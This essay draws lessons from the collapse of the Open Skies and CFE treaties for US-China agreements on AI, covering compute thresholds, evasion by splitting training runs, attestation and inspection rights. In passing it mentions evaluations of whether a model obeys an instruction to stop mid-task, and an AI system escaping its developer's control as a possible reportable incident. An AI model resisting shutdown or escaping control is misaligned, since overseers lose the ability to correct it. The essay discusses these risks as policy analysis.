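# Why the Open Skies and CFE treaties collapsed, and what that implies for agreements on AI

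## The two treaties and the AI agreements now proposed

The Treaty on Open Skies and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) are arms control agreements that NATO members negotiated with Soviet bloc states and their successors as the Cold War ended. Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The CFE Treaty capped the heavy weapons that each side could keep in Europe and let each side inspect the other. Russia and the United States have both left Open Skies. Russia has also left the CFE Treaty, and the NATO countries suspended it in response.

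Governments and researchers now discuss whether rival states, especially the United States and China, could check each other's work on advanced AI. Such an agreement would need rules about what to declare, who may inspect and what happens when a state cheats. The Open Skies and CFE treaties had such rules, and states applied them for years even though their armies did not trust each other.

### Limits, transparency and confidence

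An arms limit caps how much of something a state may have. A transparency regime is a set of agreed rules for sharing information about states' forces or activities, and it can exist with or without limits. Open Skies sets no limits, so a member could double its fleet of tanks without breaching the treaty, as long as it let observation aircraft photograph them. The CFE Treaty combined limits with transparency, and more or less had to, because a cap on tanks is worth little to a neighbour who cannot count them.

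Verification means collecting evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments and judging it against some agreed limit or declaration. Under the CFE Treaty, each state declared its military equipment, inspectors visited its bases, and any mismatch between the declaration and what they found counted against the state. Photographs from Open Skies flights could tell a government a good deal about a neighbour's army, but the treaty didn't limit the size of that army, so members could breach only the rules about the flights themselves. States also monitor each other without permission, using satellites and other remote sensors known as national technical means. How much a state can learn this way affects how much it gains from CFE inspections and Open Skies flights.

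A confidence-building measure is a lesser commitment, usually a non-binding step such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise. It is meant to reduce misunderstanding without limiting what anyone can do. The Vienna Document is a well-developed European example, under which states exchange military information every year.

Russia crossed the boundary between these categories when it suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007. It stopped supplying the detailed annual data that the treaty required, stopped notifying the other parties of changes and ended inspections. It said it would still send overall totals of its weapons as a sign of "good will". Those totals may well have been accurate, but they were only a confidence-building measure, because the other parties could no longer insist on receiving them or send anyone to check them.

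### The CFE Treaty and Open Skies

The members of NATO and of the Soviet-led Warsaw Treaty Organization signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990, and it entered into force in November 1992. To make a large surprise attack in Europe hard to prepare, it set equal ceilings for the two blocs on tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in a zone from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. These weapons were known as treaty-limited equipment. The treaty contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 pieces of it, according to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, though estimates go as low as 50,000 depending on the years included. Twenty-two states signed, and the number of parties rose to 30 after the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke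 up. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania stayed out once they became independent. The United States and Canada were parties, but their home territory lay outside the zone, so the treaty covered only the forces they kept in Europe. Questions about rules and compliance went to the Joint Consultative Group, a standing body of all the parties. Such a body is generally called a consultative commission and usually decides by consensus.

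The Treaty on Open Skies covered more territory than the CFE Treaty and required less of its parties. States signed it in March 1992, and it entered into force on 1 January 2002. Before the American withdrawal it had 34 parties, with territory stretching from Vancouver to Vladivostok, and it was the only part of the European system of conventional arms control that opened the United States and Canada to observation. Its purpose was to build trust and lower military tension. Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* describes a highly technical text of 97 pages with one simple rule, that no state may declare any area off limits and only weather or flight safety can justify restricting a flight. Each party had a yearly quota of flights, with 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 or fewer for everyone else. By 2020 the parties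 had flown more than 1,500 missions. A country without a suitable aircraft could join another country's mission, which mattered a great deal to the smaller members because most had little or no access to satellites. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, the treaty's own body, meets in Vienna and handles issues such as sensors and aircraft certification.

The two treaties declined over overlapping periods. The chronology below lists suspensions and withdrawals by the date they took effect. A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying it out but remains a party, while a state that withdraws is no longer a party.

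| Date | Treaty | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | CFE | Russia suspends the treaty |
| Late 2011 | CFE | NATO members stop carrying out the treaty towards Russia, while continuing towards the other parties |
| 2014 | Open Skies | Russia limits flights over its exclave of Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres |
| March 2015 | CFE | Russia leaves the Joint Consultative Group |
| 2018 | Open Skies | The parties fail to agree on the distribution of quotas, and no regular quota flights take place |
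| 22 November 2020 | Open Skies | The United States withdraws |
| 18 December 2021 | Open Skies | Russia withdraws |
| 7 November 2023 | CFE | Russia withdraws, and NATO announces that its members will suspend the treaty |

The treaties broke down more slowly than the word "collapse" suggests. Russia kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group for more than seven years after it stopped admitting inspectors. Most CFE parties continued to exchange data and inspect one another for most of the period in the table. Open Skies flights resumed in 2019, a year after the dispute over quotas had grounded them.

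### What states could check about AI

Proposals for AI agreements tend to focus on computing power, the training of large models, and the testing of those models. Outsiders can see more of some of these than of others.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, measured in chips or in the arithmetic they perform (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Chips appeal to arms controllers because they are physical objects. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a building that holds tens of thousands of them needs power lines and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. Governments already try to track who gets them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence from the American company Nvidia in November 2026 was the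 H200, which belongs to Nvidia's second tier. That same week, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing time. Such rentals complicate any treaty that counts hardware by country, because one country may use chips located in another.

A training run is the process that produces a model. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters. During training, chips feed it text or other data, measure how wrong its predictions are and adjust the numbers slightly, over and over, often for weeks or months. For the common kind of language model there is a handy rule of thumb:

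training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H200 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format usually used for training, but in practice it achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. The run would therefore occupy 10,000 H200s for about 18 days, and the chips alone would draw about seven megawatts. This is a modest run by the standards of 2026, when the largest are far bigger.

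Numbers this large are why people propose a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer would have to declare a training run, accept monitoring of it or forgo it. A run above a high threshold is hard to carry out without a large facility, but it is also hard to identify from outside. In satellite images, a data centre training a new model can look much the same as one answering customers' questions with an old model. This difficulty has led to interest in attestation, a tamper-evident record, usually cryptographically signed, of what a chip or computer has done. With reliable attestation, an inspector could compare a declared training run with the machines' own records, somewhat as CFE inspectors compared a declared number of tanks with the tanks on a base.

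A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and developers use it to decide whether further training or release is safe. The testers might set the model to break into a practice computer network, or see whether it obeys an instruction to stop halfway through a task. Evaluations directly test the capabilities that people fear, whereas compute is only a rough proxy for them, since two models trained with equal compute can differ a lot in what they can do. But a CFE inspector could count tanks without operating them, while testing a model requires running it. Either the tester gets to use the model, which may be among the most valuable technologies the other state has, or the tester relies on results that the other state reports.

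### What the United States and China have agreed

No agreement between the United States and China yet gives either country a right to check any of this. The two countries have a series of understandings from 2026, but the wording is less definite than headlines about a new "red telephone" made it sound.

The talks restarted at a summit in Beijing in May. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought such talks would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. This motive is more about intelligence than cooperation, and it has a precedent in Open Skies, whose flights Davis describes as a means for smaller European states to collect intelligence. In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed a dialogue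 for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. It produced two commitments on AI: a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews.com, quotes them side by side. The American text uses "super intelligence" throughout, which is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text uses "AI", although the White House said the two sides had agreed on the new name. The texts also differ on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November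 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. These differences are probably harmless, but this is the dialogue's only deadline, and on a strict reading the two versions do not overlap, because "by November" means before the month begins.

The incident channel is vaguer. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. An AI system that escapes its developer's control might qualify, as might a cyberattack by criminals using a Chinese or American model, but a government that stayed silent about either could say it had never promised to report it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, at which the two countries also agreed to speed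 up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw some value in the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

Neither government treated the arrangement as the beginning of a treaty. When asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes in its account of Bessent's 10 November speech.

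In that speech, Bessent looked ahead to the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. He expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported. Of everything the two governments have mentioned, this is closest to the model evaluations in the proposals, but it still falls short of them, because two countries can teach each other how to run a test without either revealing how its own models scored.

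Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting amid new friction over AI chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 statement in which the two countries affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Ng's AsiaOne story relies on Bessent's description and quotes no joint text, so the exact commitment is uncertain. It would also be very hard to verify, because satellites cannot show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely clicked to approve it.

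It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions neither a session nor a cancellation. The governments may regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that it would advance the dialogue. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami. Under the CFE Treaty, by comparison, the other parties knew when Russia's annual data failed to arrive, because the treaty specified what Russia had to provide and when.

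Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, written between the two summits, that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them. They also have no mechanism for verification or enforcement, so they are not arms control. Lonergan proposes to judge them as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk that an accident escalates. They could do some good by that standard. Both governments see themselves in a race, and both also worry about how AI might affect decisions on nuclear weapons. An official Chinese paper on military AI warned of strategic miscalculation and escalation as early as 2021.

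The Shenzhen understanding came two weeks after Lonergan's article, and Bessent's account of it does not change the classification. The published commitments do not specify a quantity to count or a site to visit, and they do not create a commission to hear either side's complaints about the other. Compute thresholds, data centre inspections and the sharing of evaluation results between the two countries remain proposals, so there is not yet a record of compliance or cheating to judge them by.

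## Choosing what to count

The CFE Treaty's preamble commits the parties to removing "the capability for launching surprise attack" or any other large offensive in Europe. Inspectors cannot count a capability, so the negotiators had to find objects that were essential to an attacking army and that both sides would recognise on sight.

An earlier negotiation tried to count soldiers. It ran from 1973 to 1989 and ended without a treaty, largely because the two sides never agreed on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had in Central Europe. *Inspections and Verification*, part of a 1991 US Senate report that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, describes how Western governments then switched from counting troops to counting the equipment that a Soviet offensive would depend on.

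### From surprise attack to five ceilings

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn full circle. The unladen weight excludes fuel, ammunition, the crew and any removable reactive armour. The weight threshold mattered because a gap between the definitions of tanks and troop carriers would have left some light tanks under no ceiling. NATO first proposed a minimum of 26 tonnes and then 20, while the Warsaw Pact wanted to include everything over 16. To cover vehicles that fell outside the other definitions, the negotiators created a category of "heavy armament combat vehicles" for anything of six tonnes or more with a tank-sized gun. They included aircraft and helicopters because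 the Warsaw Pact demanded it, although NATO had argued that aircraft were not critical to seizing and holding territory.

Each bloc received the same ceilings. The table lists them beside the holdings the blocs declared in November 1990. The figures for those holdings come from a history of American treaty inspections that FAS also hosts.

| Equipment | Ceiling for each bloc | Warsaw Pact states declared | NATO states declared |
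|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

On these figures, equal ceilings required the eastern states to give up about 13,200 tanks and NATO about 5,100. Most of NATO's cuts in ground equipment were to weapons that Germany had inherited from East Germany. The helicopter ceiling was above what either bloc owned, so it only limited growth. Another rule barred any country from holding more than about a third of the two blocs' combined total, which in practice restrained only the Soviet Union.

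The treaty set tighter limits for three nested areas within Europe, because a single total would have let either side mass its whole allowance along the German border. In the innermost area, made up of Germany, the Benelux countries, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, each bloc could keep 7,500 tanks in active units. The limit was 10,300 in the next area, 11,800 in the widest of the three, and 16,500 in the full zone. The northern and southern flanks had separate limits. Any other tanks had to stay in designated storage sites. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) notes that a bloc could take out at most 550 of them at a time, for no longer than 42 days. A bloc that wanted to use more of its stored tanks would first have had to break the treaty, probably in view of satellites.

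Every December each state had to declare its holdings to all the others. The main counting rule, Article III, covered every weapon of the five types inside the zone except those in seven categories, such as equipment still in manufacture, in a museum or awaiting export. The drafters evidently expected some abuse of these exceptions. If another party asked, a state that had reported unusually large numbers of exempt weapons for more than two years running had to explain why to the Joint Consultative Group.

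### How much equipment the parties destroyed

Published totals of the weapons eliminated under the CFE Treaty differ by tens of thousands. The choice of years, to which Graef attributes the range of 50,000 to over 70,000, cannot be the whole explanation. Lynn Davis (1997), in *Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty Flank Document*, told the US Senate as an under secretary of state that the parties had already eliminated more than 53,000 pieces of equipment. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* gives a smaller number, more than 52,000, for the longer period from 1992 to 2008. It also lists 17,955 voluntary reductions by states that went below their limits. If these are additional, the total is about 70,000, close to the "more than 72,000" that Rosa Hernández (2023) reports in *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*. The higher estimates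 probably include many weapons that states were not required to scrap. NATO has given a figure of over 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with any of the others.

The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy much less equipment than American officials had expected. In 1990 they told the Senate committee that the Soviet Union would have to destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment. A year later the committee put the number at about 23,000, because the Soviet Union had moved most of the equipment out of the zone before the treaty was signed.

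### The disputes of 1990 and 1991

The Soviet Union moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces east of the Ural Mountains between January 1989 and the signing of the CFE treaty in November 1990, according to its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). The treaty's ceilings did not apply to any of this equipment, because the treaty zone ended at the Urals. The total of 57,300 pieces of equipment is more than the lower estimates of what all the parties later destroyed.

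The move was legal, since no treaty was yet in force, and it wasn't secret. The chief of the Soviet general staff described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference that October, and the Soviet foreign minister sent his American counterpart a letter with numbers. Even so, the declarations the states exchanged on the eve of signature came as a shock. The Soviet declaration listed fewer than 1,000 units and sites open to inspection, though a Soviet ambassador had said weeks earlier that there would be 1,600. The Soviet Union was withdrawing from Eastern Europe and needed somewhere to put its tanks, but the Senate committee concluded that it had also wanted to avoid destroying them.

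A more serious suspicion was that some of this equipment had still been inside the zone on the day of signature. The date mattered because a state had to destroy roughly what it held at signature minus what it could keep, so omitting a tank from the declaration meant one fewer to destroy. American intelligence first estimated that the Soviet Union had failed to declare 35,000 to 40,000 pieces, then restudied the evidence and lowered the estimate to about 18,000, of which perhaps 4,000 rested on firm evidence. Critical additional views printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report give these figures, call the declaration a fraud, and argue that the Soviet Union should destroy 37,670 pieces instead of 19,670. The figures come from an advocate, and an estimate that fell by about half on review is a poor basis for setting a state's obligations. But they draw on public testimony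 by the acting head of the CIA, who said that some weapons on their way east had arrived a month or so after signature. The committee recommended ratification anyway, on condition that the United States keep asking about the discrepancy and seek further cuts if the president found that a state had declared too little.

The relabelling was easier to prove, because it appeared in the Soviet data. The Soviet high command had reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and set up new coastal defence forces under the navy. Together these units held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Another 1,701 armoured personnel carriers belonged to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which guarded and operated nuclear missiles. Moscow argued that none of this equipment counted, because the negotiating mandate excluded naval forces and because the rocket troops' vehicles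 were for internal security. The treaty text clearly supported the other 21 signatories, who replied that Article III covered all tanks in the zone and that its list of exceptions did not mention navies.

The dispute held up ratification in every signatory state until American and Soviet negotiators reached a deal, which all 22 signatories endorsed in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The American commentary in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains the terms. The Soviet Union kept its naval infantry and coastal defence weapons but promised to cut the same number of weapons elsewhere in its forces. It had to destroy or convert half of that number inside the zone, and could withdraw the other half beyond the Urals if it destroyed an equal number there. Half of the 933 tanks came to 466.5, which the Soviet side agreed to round up to 467. The naval units became subject to challenge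 inspections, which are short-notice inspections of places a state has not declared. The rocket forces could keep a capped number of personnel carriers without matching cuts.

Neither government gave up its interpretation of Article III. The drafters used the phrase equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", which let the Soviet statement refer to the naval weapons without conceding that the treaty limited them. Under the statement, all weapons of the five types would count in future, whichever service commanded them, unless the agreed texts provided otherwise. The extra cuts of 3,738 pieces, added to the 19,670 that followed from the Soviet declaration, give the Senate committee's figure of about 23,000.

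The rules for equipment beyond the Urals were weaker. Moscow pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of it by the end of 1995 and not to store the rest in ready-made sets for military units. The other parties could not inspect the work and had to rely on "sufficient visible evidence", which in practice meant what their satellites could see. According to FAS, Russia, which inherited the pledge, did little in the first years. Six weeks before the deadline, it announced that it could not afford to finish, and in May 1996 the other parties agreed to extend the deadline to 2000.

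### Edges

Each of these manoeuvres made use of the limits of a definition. The zone ended at the Urals, the cut-off date was 19 November 1990, and in the Soviet reading the treaty's coverage stopped at the navy. Definitions of weapon types could be used in the same way. Under the 1991 deal, the Soviet Union could meet part of its obligation by turning 753 troop carriers into "look-alikes", which the treaty did not limit. The conversion essentially meant removing the seats along one side and welding in ammunition racks, so the vehicles did carry fewer soldiers.

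The negotiators capped each bloc's land-based naval aircraft at 430 in a side declaration, to stop the Soviet Union from relabelling air force planes as naval ones. They set no such cap for tanks, and the Soviet Union moved tanks into the navy.

A rule about what counts gives every party a reason to look for close substitutes that don't count. Some of these will be legal, some will be cheating, and some will be disputed in more or less good faith. Drafters can't eliminate borderline cases, but they can decide who has to justify an exclusion. Article III of the CFE treaty did this well. It counted everything of a given type apart from listed exceptions, so the Soviet Union had to argue for an exception that wasn't on the list.

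### A compute threshold and its edges

A compute threshold looks cleaner than a definition of a tank, since it is a single number. Suppose a treaty requires states to declare any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. This is low by the standards of 2026, but the arithmetic works the same way at any level. A developer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that:

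10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run is three times over the threshold. If the developer spreads it over four sites with 2,500 chips each and the treaty counts each site separately, no site has to declare anything, because each performs only about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer still ends up with the same model, perhaps a little later because the sites have to exchange data over longer distances. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this kind of splitting if states ever ban large runs. Today's developers prefer a few huge data centres, but a state that wanted to evade a ban could combine clusters of, say, 5,000 chips, and inspectors might then have to monitor even fairly small sites.

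The obvious fix is an aggregation rule, under which all the computation that goes into one model counts towards its total, whoever owns the chips and wherever they are. The Soviet Union accepted a similar rule in 1991 for weapons under different commands. The treaty must then define "one model". Otherwise, a laboratory could stop a run at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, hand the partly trained parameters to a sister company and call the rest a new project. To prevent this, the total would have to follow the parameters from owner to owner. The rule would also have to cover a new model that learns from an old one's outputs, or a developer could spend most of the computation on the old model and report only the new one.

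Aggregation also makes the accounting much stricter. At the speed in the example, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and a country with a million such chips has almost 9 billion chip-hours a year. To show that too few were left over for even one hidden run, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.08 per cent of them. The CFE Treaty tolerated far larger errors. The American estimate of 18,000 undeclared pieces was equal to a quarter of everything the Soviet Union declared, but the Senate committee still thought the treaty worth ratifying, because a few thousand extra tanks would not have won a war. In AI, a single undeclared run could be the violation the treaty was meant to prevent. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP would let inspectors leave as much as 8 per cent unexplained, though the treaty would then ignore every smaller run.

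A treaty on AI compute would have to define its unit of measurement as carefully as the CFE Treaty had to define "unladen weight". Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second in a coarser number format, so the treaty would have to specify which operations it counts and in what format. It would also need a much narrower research exemption than the CFE Treaty's, which covered weapons used exclusively for research and development. That wording made sense for a few prototype tanks, but in a compute treaty it would exempt most of the training runs that anyone wants to know about.

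Better training methods can bring a run under the threshold without any relabelling. Suppose researchers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. Matching a model that took 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP then takes about 1.6 × 10²⁵ after one year and 7.8 × 10²⁴ after two, when a developer can train it on one site without declaring it. The parties can lower the threshold to keep up, but it will then also cover runs by smaller and less interesting developers, and more of them every year.

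A training threshold does not count the computation spent when a model is used. Many current models improve their answers by working through a problem at length first, so a developer can get more ability out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer. Extending the threshold to use doesn't help much, because the 10,000 chips in the example would also perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they spent the same 90 days answering customers at the same rate. The line between training and use is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how well they went. Much of the computation goes into making the attempts. A developer who wanted a low total could classify all of that computation as use, and would have a better argument for doing so than the Soviet Union had for leaving its naval infantry out of the CFE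 count.

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, Daley (2026) warns against treating these problems as one. A secret cluster is a problem of detection, and a training run split between companies or countries is one of accounting and attribution. Neither better detection nor better accounting would help against efficiency gains, because a developer who uses them to stay under the limit has complied with the rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that even a robust check that a model took fewer than a given number of operations does not show whether the limit reduces the danger. The CFE Treaty's limits were fairly closely tied to the danger, because a surprise attack on the scale NATO feared required large numbers of tanks. Nobody has shown that a dangerous AI model needs any particular amount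 of computation.

### Equal ceilings for unequal parties

When the CFE talks began, the Warsaw Pact had about 2.7 times as much of the equipment to be limited in Europe as NATO. The two sides still agreed on equal ceilings, although the Warsaw Pact had to make almost all the cuts. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to accept. Mikhail Gorbachev had announced large unilateral cuts in 1988, and by the time the treaty was signed, Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe under separate agreements with the host governments.

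An AI treaty might have to deal with a wider gap. Suppose the largest American data centre has a computing capacity of 100 and the largest Chinese one a capacity of 10. An equal cap of 50 per site would force the American operator to switch off half its machines, while the Chinese operator could expand fivefold. China might well like such a treaty. The United States would be giving up a lead that its export controls are meant to protect, and it has no existing plans to shrink its data centres that a treaty could formalise. Daley argues more generally that a state which expects its lead to be decisive has little reason to join even a regime of mutual warning, let alone a cap.

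Equality could still work in two other forms. Like the CFE ceiling on helicopters, a cap of 150 would require no cuts now but would limit future growth. The United States would reach it first, so Washington would have to value limiting China's future growth more than continuing its own. Alternatively, the treaty could leave total capacity uncapped and apply one threshold to individual runs, so that both countries declare the same kind of project. The United States would probably declare more of them, just as the Soviet Union had to accept more inspections than any other country, but it would keep its hardware. This seems the more realistic bargain as long as one country is far ahead.

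### A measure for the next few years

Despite these gaps, compute is a better thing to count than most of the alternatives. Nobody can count dangerous capabilities directly, and a limit on the number of researchers would run into the same problems as the troop talks of the 1970s. Daley defends counting compute because a large training run leaves evidence before the model is finished. This timing matters because a finished model can be copied in a moment. Scher and Thiergart add that the supply chain for AI chips is narrow, which makes it easier to find out how many chips exist and who has them.

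Daley also insists that compute is not a permanent proxy, and the history of the CFE Treaty supports this. Its five categories fitted the armies of 1990 but mostly missed long-range precision weapons and uncrewed systems, which Graef expects any successor to have to deal with too. Tanks remained useful to count for a few decades, but a particular compute threshold may last only two or three years before more efficient training or heavier use of finished models makes it misleading.

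A treaty can be drafted so that its technical details can be updated without amending it. The CFE negotiators put the general definition of a tank in the main text and the list of existing models in a protocol, and they agreed that updates to the list would not count as amendments. A compute treaty could likewise put the duty to declare large runs in the main text and the FLOP threshold for "large", with an expiry date, in an annex.

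## Setting rights of access to territory and sites

After settling what to count, the drafters of an agreement have to decide who may inspect it. The Open Skies and CFE treaties gave each party a right to enter the others' territory and set detailed rules on how often it could do so, how much warning it had to give and what the host could refuse. Most of the serious disputes about Open Skies were over these rules.

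### One Open Skies mission

Each party's passive quota was the number of flights it had to accept in a year. Its active quota was the number it could make, which could not exceed its passive quota. The treaty annex in the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* gives passive quotas of 42 each to the United States and the Russia–Belarus pair, 12 each to seven medium-sized powers such as Germany and Turkey, and as few as two to Portugal.

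The parties then negotiated every autumn who would fly over whom. *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer, 2018) counts about 100 missions in 2017, the same as the yearly average given in *Closing the Open Skies* (Kertysova, 2021). In 2017, Russia flew 42 missions over NATO countries, seven of them over the United States. The United States flew 16 over Russia and Belarus. NATO members had agreed not to fly over one another, so nearly all of them wanted flights over Russia and Belarus.

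Suppose Norway wants to photograph a Russian air base. Under the text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), Norway must notify Russia, and every other party at the same time, at least 72 hours before its team arrives. The notice covers the crew, the aircraft and the approximate flight distance, but not the route. Russia has 24 hours to acknowledge the notice and may insist that the Norwegians use a Russian aircraft.

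When the Norwegians land, Russian officials check that the cameras stayed covered on the way in, and then examine the aircraft and its sensors. The Norwegians must finish the mission within 96 hours of landing. They don't hand over their route until they reach the airfield where the observation flight will begin. The route may include any point in Russia, even in airspace that Russia classes as hazardous, but it may not exceed the maximum distance for that airfield, circle a point, cross itself or come within ten kilometres of the border with a state outside the treaty.

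Russia has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It may propose them only because of weather, the condition of an airfield or a breach of the planning rules, and no change may put any point in the country out of view. If the two sides still disagree after eight hours, the Norwegians can go home without using up one of their allotted flights. Otherwise they take off at least 24 hours after submitting the plan. Spitzer notes that this delay gives the host time to cover sensitive equipment, so the flights were best at monitoring things that change slowly, such as airfields, barracks and missile sites.

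Russian monitors fly on the aircraft, and air traffic controllers must give it priority over regular traffic. Nobody may transmit images during the flight. After landing, the crew seals the film or tape in front of both sides. Each side gets a set, and any other party to the treaty can buy a copy. Russia gained less than others from this sharing because NATO members took no pictures of each other that Russia could request, as the Russian Foreign Ministry complained in *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020).

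These rules held up in at least one crisis. Between April and July 2014, during the fighting in eastern Ukraine, Russia let Western states fly about 20 missions along its side of the border. The Russian ministry says the images proved that Russia was not massing troops there.

### CFE inspections

CFE inspectors visited bases on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection* defines a declared site as everything inside its outer boundary, plus associated firing ranges, storage areas and railway loading facilities where weapons limited by the treaty are routinely present. The inspectors gave notice, landed at an agreed point of entry and named the site they wanted to see, and the host could not refuse. They counted the weapons and wrote a factual report, to which the escorts could add comments.

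Challenge inspections covered the rest of the treaty zone. Once in the country, the inspection team drew a boundary around an area of up to 65 square kilometres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Section VIII. Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas* describes the procedure. The host had two hours to answer. If it agreed, it could spend up to six hours preparing and had to deliver the team within nine hours of accepting, or 15 in difficult terrain. The inspectors would therefore normally reach the area within 11 hours of naming it. Escorts could hold them back from particular parts, and the team could cancel the inspection if a delay exceeded four hours.

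The host could also refuse access. It then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty. The refusal did not count against the inspection team's quota, and the team could choose somewhere else. Refusing was legal but drew attention, and other states could watch the area by satellite to see whether any tanks left.

### The distance limit over Kaliningrad

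Kaliningrad is a small, heavily militarised part of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. Observation flights could reach it from Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow, and could cover up to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Russian ministry, some crews between 2012 and 2014 used about 1,600 kilometres of that allowance to fly back and forth over the region, which disrupted its only international airport. This was probably within the rules, because a crew that flies parallel lines neither circles nor crosses its own path. Russia says it asked for restraint and did not get it. It then capped flights over the region at 500 kilometres, a restriction that Kertysova traces to a Polish flight in 2014.

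In 2015 five missions proposed longer routes, including a Romanian-American one of 772 kilometres, and Russia rejected them all. *Russian violations of the Open Skies Treaty?* (Vessel of Interest, 2016) reproduces the US State Department report that gives these details. The United States argues that a maximum distance applies to an airfield, and that nothing in the treaty lets the host set a lower one for part of its territory. A consultative commission decision also forbids states to reduce an airfield's maximum, and requires them to open their whole territory without making observers fly more missions to see it.

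Russia replied that a state may designate an additional airfield and set a distance for it, as the United States had done for Alaska. It also said that crews could still use the rest of their 5,500 kilometres elsewhere in Russia, and that 500 kilometres was enough to reach any point in Kaliningrad. The Heritage Foundation (2020) also notes that the 500-kilometre cap did not put any part of Kaliningrad off limits.

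Reaching any point is different from photographing the whole region, which depends on how wide a strip the cameras cover. If Kaliningrad has an area of roughly 15,000 square kilometres, the share that one flight can photograph is at most:

distance × strip width ÷ 15,000

The strip widths in this table are illustrative and do not describe any particular camera.

| Strip width | 500 km flight | 772 km flight | 1,600 km flight |
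|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 33% | 51% | 100% |
| 20 km | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km | 100% | 100% | 100% |

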